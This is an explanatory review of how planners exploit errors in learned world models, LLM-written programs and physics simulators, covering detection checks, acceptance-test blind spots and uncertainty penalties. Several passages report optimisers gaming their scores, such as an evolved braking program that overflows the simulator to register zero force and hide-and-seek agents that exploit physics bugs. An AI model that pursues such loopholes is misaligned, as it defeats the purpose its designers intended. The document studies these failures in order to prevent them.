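The models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions. Suppose an agent moves along a line, taking steps of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 in one block and 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 in another. Both blocks move it 3 units, so the states before and after show the total but not the individual steps. If the two blocks are equally common, the best guess for the steps is 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. This guess has the right total but is wrong about four of the five steps in either block, so a check on individual steps would penalize both blocks even though the model correctly predicted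 the state after each one.

The same thing happened in TwoRoom. A small network given the two states could predict the sum of the actions, explaining 96% of its variance. A network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than always predicting their average, and making it more than twenty times larger barely helped.

The check therefore works with sums:

1. Train a small network g on the world model's own training data. Given the encoded states before and after a block, it estimates the sum of the block's actions.
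2. During planning, let the world model predict the states ẑ₀, ẑ₁, … that a candidate plan would produce.
3. Apply g to each pair of neighbouring predicted states and compare its estimate with s(aₜ), the sum of the actions that the plan contains for block t.
4. Average the squared mismatches over the plan's H blocks and add the result to the predicted cost.

In symbols, the mismatch of a plan a is

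r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

and the planner minimizes

ĉ(a) + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r(a),

where ĉ is the predicted cost and σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. The ratio puts the two quantities on the same scale. With β = 1, a candidate whose mismatch is one standard deviation larger than another's needs a predicted cost one standard deviation lower to tie with it. Tian and colleagues chose β on separate problems.

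The check can work without identifying adversarial plans, as long as it penalises them more than good plans by a margin larger than their advantage in predicted cost. On Wall, it raised the success of CEM's final plan from 0.39 to 0.76 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It didn't require retraining the world model, and it added 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

The table gives each planner's adversarial rate without the check, and the success rate of its final plan with and without the check. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the average of its candidates, and the success rates are for a sampled plan, which is what its released version executes.

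| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 | +0.31 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 | +0.37 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 | +0.04 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 | +0.38 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.10 |
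| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 | +0.15 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 | +0.04 |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.15 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 | −0.08 |

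All seven planners with high rates improved. Reacher, an arm driven by torques at its joints, improved only a little, probably because the effects of torques don't simply add up within a block. Success fell for five of the six planners with low rates, and Tian and colleagues advise leaving those planners unchanged.

Simpler remedies helped CEM less on Wall. Stopping at the best round gave a success rate of 0.56, checking individual actions gave 0.64, and penalizing plans on which five versions of the predictor disagreed gave 0.61. Tripling the number of candidates without the check gave 0.45. The check doesn't make unlimited search safe, however, because success on Wall still fell to 0.65 when CEM used it and ran for 60 rounds instead of 30.

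### The mislabelled positions behind the Wall failures

The high adversarial rate on Wall came from a mistake in the data. DINO-WM learns from video frames and a record of the agent's position. In the frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. CEM exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

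Tian and colleagues used the simulator to correct the positions, then trained the model a little further. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. To test whether the extra training alone explained the gains, they repeated it with the original positions. On a subset of 50 problems, success reached only 0.42, compared with 0.84 using the corrected positions.

The faulty model's error on validation data had been normal. This would be expected if those data contained the same wrong positions, because a model that reproduced them would be scored as correct. An acceptance test based on held-out recordings would pass the model for the same reason.

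The finding also makes the Wall result weaker evidence about longer search in general. The steep fall from 0.56 to 0.39 mostly shows how CEM responds to one large, systematic error, and performance would probably fall much less with a model trained on correct data. The wrong labels can't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher, which use different data, but the net decline on Cube was only four percentage points.

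### Cases where more search helps

A longer search often improves plans. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) reports this on Cube for two other world models with a gradient-based planner. As the number of search rounds rose from 10 to 200, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.7% with one model and from 66.3% to 79.1% with the other.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small CEM search, with 5 rounds of 64 candidates, to the usual 30 rounds of 300. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, a single plan made with JEPA-WM succeeded in 12.5% of episodes after the small search and 67.4% after the large one. Success on Wall also rose, from 27.1% to 73.6%. These results show that a search can also stop too early. However, testing only two budgets can't show whether success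 peaks somewhere between them, and the larger search had more candidates in each round as well as more rounds.

Zhang and Li also found that the model's scores become uninformative as the search narrows. They executed every candidate from the last round. On PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, the top-scored candidate after the small search succeeded in 56.2% of episodes, compared with 34.0% for one picked at random. After the large search, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% and the random one in 76.9%. At least one candidate in the final round succeeded in 91.7% of episodes, but the scores no longer helped identify it. This fits the finding by Tian and colleagues that differences in predicted cost late in the search are mostly error.

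*Dream-MPC*, which found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on its swinging-arm task, searches very little. At each step, it takes five candidates from a trained policy and improves each once, which requires 75 evaluations of the world model. Two older planners in the same comparison need 120,000. The policy also trains inside the world model, but the model keeps learning from new episodes throughout training, whereas Tian and colleagues worked with finished models. With more rounds of improvement or a longer horizon, performance fell in some environments, which *Dream-MPC* tentatively attributes to inaccuracies in the model. The small gap on one task is therefore good evidence that light search in a regularly updated model can be safe, but it provides little evidence about heavy search.

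### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can fail because it never evaluates a good plan, or because it evaluates one but ranks a bad plan higher. A longer search will help if the driver's planner hasn't evaluated the high street route, but it won't change the choice if the planner has already evaluated all three routes and chosen the closed bridge.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish search failures from scoring failures. They take a task with a known solution, such as a recorded demonstration, and compute the solution's predicted cost. If this cost is lower than that of every recorded candidate, they call the failure a search failure, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had found it. Otherwise, they call it a scoring failure.

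Search failures accounted for 29 of 34 failures on PushT with DINO-WM, 23 of 28 on PushT with JEPA-WM, and 19 of 25 on Wall. The result was the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors. In all 67 failures there with DINO-WM, at least one candidate scored as well as the known solution or better.

On Metaworld, the problem was the model's predictions, not the use of distance to the goal to score plans. Jia and colleagues found that this distance separated successes from failures well when computed from the frames the simulator actually reached (AUROC 0.94), but barely better than chance when computed from the model's predictions (0.54). Within a single task, the predicted distance ranked a success ahead of a failure only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

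Searching four times as many candidates raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. They rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Jia and colleagues also compared choosing actions with and without a world model. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they retrieved 30 similar stretches of recorded demonstrations. Using the world model to pick the best of the 30 solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging the 30 action sequences without a world model solved 127. Averaging also did better when only the object's final position counted. But it solved only 13 tasks when the retrieval step did not use information about where the robot's hand should end up.

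The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues made DINO-WM's predictor less precise by storing its numbers with fewer bits, the share of scoring failures on PushT rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

Jia and colleagues' Wall result seems to conflict with that of Tian and colleagues, who blame model error. The two teams used different versions of DINO-WM, which probably explains part of the conflict. They also define failures differently, so both can be right about the same one. Suppose CEM finds a working plan with a predicted cost of 5 and later replaces it with a failing plan that scores 3, while a known solution that it never tried would score 2. Jia and colleagues would label this a search failure, and Tian and colleagues would count it as a solution lost to model error. On Wall, Jia and colleagues recorded only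 the final round of candidates, so their test couldn't detect working plans that CEM had found and dropped.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

A plan's score can be misleading even when the world model's predictions are perfect. A spot beside a wall may seem close to a goal on the other side, even if the route around the wall is long. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), a planner that minimized the plain distance between encodings stopped near the wall. When the researchers replaced that distance with a measure of whether one state can be reached from another, the planner got the agent through the doorway using the same world model.

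Zhang and Li separated prediction errors from scoring errors by scoring the real frames that candidate plans reached instead of the predicted ones. They measured how much worse the top-scored plan was than the best available, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best and 1 means picking at random. On PointMaze, using real frames reduced this gap from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of it came from prediction errors. On Push-T, the gap fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so a better predictor would hardly help there.

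The score can also apply to the wrong moment. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studies planners that optimize a long sequence of actions but carry out only the first few before replanning. The usual score depends on where the agent would be at the end of the full sequence, but the agent always replans before then. For example, a driver with a 20-minute trip might make a 25-minute plan, follow it for 5 minutes and then make a new 25-minute plan. Waiting 5 minutes before driving scores as well as leaving at once, because both plans end at the destination, so the driver could wait forever.

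When Vesessook and Yang scored plans at the last step before replanning, performance recovered on PushT and TwoRoom, so a fault in the scoring could be mistaken for a fault in the world model. The change wasn't enough for navigation tasks where the direct route is misleading. On those tasks, the best planner with a single distance-like score succeeded 26.5% of the time, while one that moved between waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Their objection about scoring doesn't affect the single-plan results of Tian and colleagues, who carried out each plan to the end.

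### What replanning repairs and what it hides

Most benchmarks report success with replanning, which gives the agent a chance to recover from a bad plan. Zhang and Li found that, after the large search, replanning raised JEPA-WM's success from 77.1% to 91.0% on PointMaze and from 73.6% to 87.5% on Wall, but only from 67.4% to 68.1% on Push-T.

Replanning can also hide large differences in the quality of single plans. On PointMaze, the success rate with replanning was about 90% after both the small and the large search. Without replanning, it was 61.8% after the small search and 77.1% after the large one. Zhang and Li therefore recommend also reporting success without replanning and a direct measure of how well the model ranks candidates.

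Tian and colleagues' results show how easily replanning can hide the decline on Wall. CEM's success rate was 0.88 with the benchmark's usual procedure, which replans, compared with 0.39 for a single plan after 30 rounds of search. Replanning explains only part of this difference, because the usual procedure also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the decline begins. Its success rate was 0.54 after the first plan and 0.88 after the second. Adding the round-trip check raised the final rate only to 0.89.

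On Cube, more failures remained after replanning. Replanning raised CEM's success rate from 0.64 to 0.70, and adding the check raised it to 0.81. The agent could observe its mistakes, but each new search still used the same faulty model.

Replanning can even make exploitation worse. Many planners save time by starting each search from the previous plan. Boney and colleagues point out that this effectively runs the search for many more rounds before the planner chooses each action. When they used replanning on half-cheetah, the gradient-based search failed completely and drove the simulator into unstable states, while CEM still got the runner moving.

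## Written models and simulators that leave out a rule

A world model written as a program can be exactly right in every situation its rules cover and completely wrong in one its author forgot, whereas a learned model is usually a little wrong almost everywhere. Javier Aguilar Martín of AGILabs studied such omissions in two 2026 papers. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* is mostly about board games, and *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* is about simulated machines.

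### How a program becomes a world model

In the board-game experiments, as in Murphy's work, a language model writes a Python program from a game's rules and some sample play. The sample games here consist of random moves. If the program gets any sampled position wrong, the language model receives the mismatch and revises its code, normally up to five times. The program passes the acceptance test once it reproduces every sampled transition.

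A conventional planner, Monte Carlo tree search, chooses the moves. Before each move, it simulates several hundred games in the program, devotes more of them to moves that have led to wins so far, and then makes the move it tried most often. Using a program written by GPT-5.4 mini, this planner won 29 of 30 Connect Four games against the same model choosing its moves directly.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, show the benefit of a correct program. One of their three test worlds simulates a software team that ships features while bugs and technical debt (shortcuts that cause later bugs) pile up. Programs written from the rules predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps without a mistake. A language model that predicted each next state itself predicted none of the 24 runs correctly, because its errors compounded.

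However, the language model can lose rules while writing the program. When Schwoebel and colleagues had a small model with 7 billion parameters write programs for worlds with four interacting rules, the programs answered every test question correctly. Accuracy fell to 53% with eight rules and 15% with sixteen.

The acceptance test works when the rules are complete and the game is small. Aguilar Martín checked an accepted tic-tac-toe program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the planner. In three less familiar games, the programs either failed the test or matched the real rules almost perfectly in the positions the planner visited.

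### A rule that random games rarely reach

A missing rule will go undetected by the test only if it matters in skilled play and hardly ever comes up in random play. Such rules are surprisingly hard to find, because random players reach by chance most things that a planner can force. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four, and each one that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games.

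In a chess-like game on a 5×5 board, each side tries to capture the other's general. Random games usually end early, while planners often manoeuvre until they reach the 100-move limit. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the side with more pieces if both generals are still alive at the limit. The tiebreak decided 2.5% of random games and about half of the games between planners. The figure for planners is rough, since only 27.5% of games reached the limit in a separate run of 120 games with a smaller search budget.

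To isolate the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín gave the planner a hand-written program that was correct except for a missing tiebreak rule. Against an opponent that planned with the full rules, the planner scored 0.404 per game, counting a draw as half a win. With the full rules, the same planner scored 0.495. The two versions played 4,800 games in total, enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

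The language model's own programs did worse. It wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak. For ten of them, the sample happened to include a game decided by the tiebreak, and all ten failed the test. Nine of the other ten passed with 100% accuracy, but they scored only 0.345 on average, against a fair baseline of 0.499, perhaps because they had other small faults. When the rules included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

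A program without the tiebreak still agreed with the real game on at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. Errors confined to the last position of some games barely lower this percentage, but those positions determine who wins.

### The chance that a sample misses the rule

Suppose a random run involves the missing rule with probability r. It avoids the rule with probability 1 − r, and if the runs are independent, the chance that N of them all avoid it is

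(1 − r)ᴺ.

In the board game, r is 0.0253 and the sample had about 40 games, so the chance of missing the tiebreak is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%. For a rarer rule with r = 0.0024, the chance that 200 runs all miss it is 0.9976²⁰⁰, or about 62%, so the faulty program is more likely to pass than to fail. Getting that chance down to 5% would take about 1,250 runs, because N has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9976. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/r runs to get the chance of missing a rule down to 5%.

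Multiplying this probability by the loss from the omission gives the expected harm. In the board game, that is 0.36 × 0.091, or about 0.03 of a win per game. Omitting a common rule does little expected harm because the test nearly always detects the omission. As the rule gets rarer, the expected harm rises towards the full loss and stays there, provided the planner keeps encountering the rule.

A developer can't calculate r for a forgotten rule, but can use the same formula to put an upper limit on it. If a fault affected 1.5% of random runs, the chance of seeing no mismatch in 200 runs would be slightly less than 5%. After 200 fresh runs without a mismatch, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that any remaining fault affects less than 1.5% of random runs. This limit applies only to random runs, so the fault could still affect any share of the planner's play.

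### A cart that keeps pushing against a wall

The main example in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* is a cart on a straight track. The cart starts near position 0, and the planner pushes it left or right for 80 steps. There is a small reward to the left of position −6 and one about three times as large to the right of position 12, but a wall blocks the way to the larger reward. The model has exactly the right equations of motion but leaves out the wall.

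The planner replans after every push, but always with the same faulty model, in which the cart rolls through the wall and collects the larger reward. The real wall stops the cart, and the planner pushes it to the right again. The cart stayed pinned against the wall in all 20 episodes at every wall position. With the correct model, the same planner went left and earned 17.77.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Reward earned with the faulty model |
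|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | almost 0 | less than 0.001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | less than 0.001 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | less than 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

The planner does about equally badly wherever the wall stands, but the wall's position affects the chance that anybody notices the fault beforehand. Aguilar Martín also ran the 40-run acceptance test 300 times with the wall at 8, and the faulty model passed 67% of the time, close to the prediction.

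The acceptance test is much better at catching errors that affect every step, even harmless ones. A model with twice the true drag failed all 300 tests, yet the planner performed no worse with it. A model with 3% too much drag was also harmless, and it nearly always passed. But when the wall was far enough away, the test usually accepted a model that left the cart stuck. Changing the tolerance doesn't fix this, because hitting the wall produces an error far above any sensible tolerance. The test catches that error only if a sampled run reaches the wall.

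A smooth model would find it harder to hide such an error. Suppose that a change of one unit in the state or action never changes the model's prediction, or the real outcome, by more than L units. If the two disagree by η at some point, they must still disagree by more than ε everywhere within a distance of

(η − ε) / (2L),

because the disagreement can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance. With η = 4.2, ε = 0.2 and L = 2, that distance is 1, and a random run may well pass through a region of that size. A rigid wall escapes this argument because the real outcome jumps: a slightly harder push is the difference between rolling on and stopping dead. The program can therefore match reality exactly until the moment of contact.

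In the one configuration that Aguilar Martín tried, switching the planner to CEM nearly eliminated the damage because its search simulated crossing the boundary less often. This was lucky and doesn't make CEM a safeguard, since a search that misses a reward that exists only in the model can also miss a real one.

### Whether examples can supply the missing rule

When a sampled run does involve the missing rule, the program fails the test and the language model receives the failed prediction. The model may still not work out the rule, as happened in the board game. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini 54 real examples of the tiebreak and twelve rounds of revision, and the resulting programs matched 95.9% of the test transitions but still lacked the rule. Invented positions that could never arise in play reduced the accuracy of the larger model's program to 0.4%.

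The feedback may have been part of the problem, because it cut off each error message before the expected result. Aguilar Martín found and fixed this fault and tried again, but none of the 12 new programs contained the tiebreak. The language model did write the tiebreak correctly on its first attempt when the rules mentioned it.

Examples usually worked for the cart and for a pendulum that hits a hard stop. In 105 of 111 attempts where the sample included a collision, the language model wrote the exact rule, for instance that a cart reaching position 8 stops there. In two of the six failures, it wrote a patch that covered only collisions like those in the sample. In the other four, it wrote the correct stop for the pendulum but added a nonexistent one in a part of the swing that the sample never reached.

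Examples never worked in two dimensions, where an object moves across a flat surface and freezes when it tries to enter a circular patch. Aguilar Martín tried circles and squares, more detailed prompts with three times the budget, and a second family of language models. None of the 156 programs had the right region, and the most common mistake was a straight boundary in place of the circle.

The samples often contained enough information to find the circle. A standard three-line least-squares fit recovered its centre and radius to within 0.1 in 12 of 20 samples. The language model could fit a number but couldn't find where the rule applied. It worked out the radius in all 20 samples when given the shape and the centre, but never found the circle when given only the shape.

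Many attempts shared the same random runs, so the counts overstate the evidence. The 111 attempts used 36 distinct sets of runs, and the 156 used 20. Still, a result of 0 out of 156 leaves little doubt about the models and prompts in the study.

Schwoebel and colleagues found a similar limit in their software-team world. A program written from the rules answered all the test questions correctly, but one written only from recorded transitions answered 43% correctly. A model with about four times as many parameters scored 33%. The missing rule linked technical debt to new bugs, an effect that appears only at levels of debt that random actions rarely reach.

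In a separate experiment with 108 candidate rules, Schwoebel and colleagues found the true rule faster by choosing each action to rule out as many candidates as possible. This took 11.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for random actions when they succeeded. For two of the five hidden rules, random actions never identified the rule within the budget.

### One planner's game among 2,000

If the planner reaches states that random runs don't, the obvious remedy is to include some of the planner's runs in the test. Aguilar Martín demonstrates this with Beacon, an invented game of hidden information. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. For eight rounds, each player must choose between a safe move and one that loses immediately, and the player's own type determines which is which. The survivors then guess each other's type, which their moves have revealed.

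Aguilar Martín wrote the faulty model by hand. It is correct until the final guess, where it reverses the opponent's type. A test on 2,000 random games found no mistake in 8,156 checks. Random games rarely reach the final guess, because a random player has an even chance of surviving each round, so both players survive all eight with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. The planner that relied on the model then lost all 1,200 of its games.

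The 2,000 random games had a 97% chance of missing the model's error. Aguilar Martín then replaced one of them with a game between planners that used the correct rules. The planners reached the final guess, and the model failed the test with four mismatches.

This remedy depends on a trusted source of correct play. A planner that uses the faulty model to choose the test games could avoid the situations where the model is wrong. Sometimes, though, the faulty planner's own behavior is enough to expose the error. The cart's planner drives into the wall in every episode, so a single real run would reveal the problem. In the board game, adding a few games by skilled players lowered the incomplete program's accuracy from 100% to 99.96%, enough to fail a test that requires perfection. The test then shows that something is missing, but a person may still have to write the rule.

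Fresh random data help less. In most of these experiments, the language model revised its program on the same runs that later served as the acceptance test. Aguilar Martín took 650 programs that had scored 100% and tested each on 40 new runs, and 40 of the programs failed. But a second random sample has the same effect as making the first one longer. With the wall at position 10, it lowers the chance that the data contain no collision from 91% to 83%. Three of the four programs with an imaginary pendulum stop also passed the new test, because no run reached the stop's supposed position.

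Schwoebel and colleagues instead had language models write several programs simulating the same world and looked for disagreements between them. On 30 programs and 900 checks, the majority answer was always right, so every answer that differed from it was wrong. But if the written rules omit the wall, all the programs will probably omit it too, and so agree.

All the evidence about omitted tiebreaks and walls comes from one author and a handful of small worlds. Aguilar Martín designed the main examples to contain a rule that is rare in random runs and important to a planner. They show that a model can get a perfect test score and still lead to terrible plans, but they don't show how often this happens in programs that people use. Newer language models may also be better than GPT-5.4 at inferring rules from examples, but the formula for the miss probability would stay the same because it depends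 only on the sample.

### Using a language model's predictions directly

A planner can also predict the result of each action by asking a language model instead of running a program. Schwoebel and colleagues compared the two approaches in the software-team world. The score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the technical debt.

| Method | Steps of look-ahead | Score |
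|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true rules | 3 | 7.5 |
| Planning with the generated program | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple rule of thumb, no model | none | 5.0 |
| Random actions | none | 3.8 |
| Planning with a language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 |

Planning with the language model's predictions gave a result of zero, which was worse than acting at random. Formatting problems may explain some of this failure, because the software treated an action as having no effect when the language model's reply wasn't in a readable format. Schwoebel and colleagues didn't record how often this happened. The language model was also a small one that runs on a laptop, far behind current systems, and it was so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead.

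Their other results make it plausible that bad predictions alone can do this. With models trained on 10,000 recorded transitions, a planner scored −7.4 using a linear model and −2.6 using a small neural network. But it scored 5.7 using a model that looked up the most similar recorded transition, so learned models didn't always hurt.

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes a related problem in language agents, which imagine the results of their actions as they reason. A false belief about the current state can persist and distort later decisions. Adding a small learned transition model reduced this problem on four planning benchmarks and raised the success rate.

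### Constraints that never reach the solver

Language models also write models for optimization software, which companies use to plan production, deliveries and staffing. The user describes the problem in ordinary language, and the language model turns the description into variables, constraints and an objective, then into code for a solver. If the code omits a constraint, an exact solver will violate it whenever doing so improves the objective.

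Suppose a shop needs 40 units of a product this month and 60 next month. Units cost £10 now and £12 next month, storing one until next month costs £1, and the storeroom holds 30. The best plan is to buy 70 now, store 30 and buy 30 later, for £700 + £30 + £360 = £1,090. If the code leaves out the storeroom limit, the solver's plan will be to buy all 100 now, for £1,000 + £60 = £1,060. That plan appears £30 cheaper, but the shop can't carry it out because it would have to store 60 units in a room that holds 30.

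Now suppose the shop needs only 25 units next month. With or without the limit, the best plan is to buy 65 now and store 25, which costs £675. The two programs give the same answer, so a test that compares costs would pass both. Likewise, the driver's map was harmless when the closed bridge wasn't on the fastest route.

Researchers commonly grade a generated model by solving it and comparing its optimal value with the known answer. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that for some language models, up to 31.1% of the outputs that passed this test were still wrong. A generated model might allow "at most two" where the description requires "exactly two", or allow fractions of an item that comes only in whole units. In other cases, the constraint appears in the mathematical formulation but not in the code, so a person who reads only the mathematics won't notice the omission. The paper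 lists 83 types of error, 31 of which concern constraints.

Their detector, also called OptArgus, is a group of language-model agents that compares the description, the mathematics and the code. A coordinator sends each case to specialists in objectives, variables, constraints and implementation, then combines their findings. Li and colleagues tested it on 484 correct models, 1,266 with inserted errors, and 6,292 written by language models and labelled by experts. Compared with a single agent that checked everything at once, OptArgus raised fewer false alarms, located the inserted errors more accurately and was better at detecting errors in the language models' output.

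Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, give three reasons not to rely on optimal values to grade answers. Two different models can have the same optimal value for one set of numbers and different values for another, as in the storeroom example. A problem with no feasible solution has no optimal value to compare. And solving a large problem can take days on many processors.

ORGEval compares the structure of the two models instead. It represents each model as a graph, with a node for every variable and every constraint, and a line connecting each variable to the constraints it appears in. The lines are labeled with the coefficients and the nodes with the other numbers. If a model leaves out the storeroom limit, its graph is missing a node, whatever the demand is.

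To compare two graphs, ORGEval gives each node a colour based on its own data and repeatedly updates it using the colours of its neighbours. If the two graphs end up with different sets of colours, the models differ. Matching colours don't always prove that the graphs are the same. Wang and colleagues identify a class of graphs for which they do, and ORGEval also checks whether the graphs belong to that class.

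The comparison allows a different order or different variable names, but it rejects some reformulations that have the same solutions. It also needs a correct model to compare with. That makes it suitable for grading language models on a benchmark, but not for a shop that needs a language model to write its model, because the shop doesn't have a correct one yet. OptArgus can work from the description alone, provided the description mentions the storeroom.

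*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) points out that business analysts tend to omit assumptions that seem obvious to them. The ORPilot system therefore interviews users, one question at a time, and asks them to confirm a summary of the problem before it writes any code.

ORPilot's automatic repairs are less likely to help with an omission. It sends the code back to the language model if the program crashes, no solution is feasible, or the objective can improve without limit. Dropping a constraint never makes a feasible problem infeasible. It can remove the last limit on the objective, which would trigger a repair, but in the storeroom example the solver would return a plan for £1,060. A mistaken extra constraint is more likely to trigger a repair because it can leave no feasible plan. Catching the missing constraint requires checking the plan itself, as railway planners do when they run detailed track-level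 checks on a draft timetable.

### Physics simulators and the sim-to-real gap

Physics simulators also simplify. MuJoCo, for example, relaxes the constraint that bodies can't overlap. It lets touching bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a force, because this soft contact is easier to compute than perfectly rigid contact. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

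Search methods have exploited gaps in simulators for decades. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulator in 1994, warned that evolution would exploit any bug that let energy leak into the system, even a rounding error. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected later cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one from the 1990s, a program was evolved to brake landing aircraft with as little force as possible. It applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft received a perfect score.

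*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes several exploits that OpenAI saw in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. After the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground. In some runs, hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to push the ramps out of the arena.

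Whether a loophole matters depends on where the plan will run. The box-riding did no harm because the agents only had to act in the simulated arena. The same trick would be model exploitation if an engineer trained a robot in the simulator and expected it to ride boxes across a real floor.

Learned simulators can have the same type of loophole, even though no engineer wrote it. In a recent example, the robot model in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* treats missed grasps as successful. Testing a robot's policy inside the model used to train it would count those misses as successes. Schwoebel and colleagues note that a score from a learned simulator includes the simulator's own error. Training across many versions of a simulator, a method called domain randomization, can stop a policy from depending on one exact value for friction or weight, but it won't add a wall that is missing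 from every version.

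## Safeguards used in AI planning

Many safeguards against model exploitation come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the real world until training ends. The policy is often trained inside a world model built from the same recordings. Because no new data comes in to correct the model, researchers try to keep the policy away from situations where the model is likely to be wrong.

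### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, set the pattern. Both train several models on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. The models in such an ensemble tend to agree about situations that the recordings cover well and to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form of the penalized reward:

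r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here r is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u is the uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. The policy trains on r̃ rather than r, with training otherwise unchanged. MOReL instead compares the models in pairs, treats a situation as unknown if their predictions differ too much, and ends the imagined episode there with a penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches, applying a penalty in familiar situations and ending the episode in unfamiliar ones.

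Suppose the driver has three maps, each made from different trip records. They give times of 12, 18 and 24 minutes for the bridge and 25, 26 and 27 for the high street. The averages are 18 and 26, and the standard deviations are 6 and 1. Because shorter times are better, the planner adds the penalty, λ times the standard deviation, to the average and picks the route with the lower score. With λ = 2, the bridge scores 18 + 12 = 30 and the high street 26 + 2 = 28, so the planner picks the high street. With λ = 1, the scores are 24 and 27, so it picks the bridge and the driver ends up at the barrier.

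The choice of λ matters just as much on a robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside a model with five predictors. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors, but outside the model the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policies kept to behavior the model predicted well and became overcautious. An intermediate value worked best, but the team could tell only by testing the policies outside the model.

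### Errors that every model shares

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the uncertainty estimates in the released version of that robot model. Predictions tended to be worse when the predictors disagreed more. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. But the disagreement badly understated the size of the errors. If the estimates were accurate and the errors normally distributed, 68% of the errors would fall within one standard deviation. Only 16% did one step ahead, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

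A single larger λ would not correct the estimates at every step, because the factor needed to restore the 68% rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. One reason is that the software feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors after each step, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart. When Singh let each one continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. The predictors also share 89% of their parameters, so an error in the shared part affects them all. Fully separate models did better, but their error estimates were still too small. Singh used data from one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so it is unclear how much the underestimation harms the robot's behaviour.

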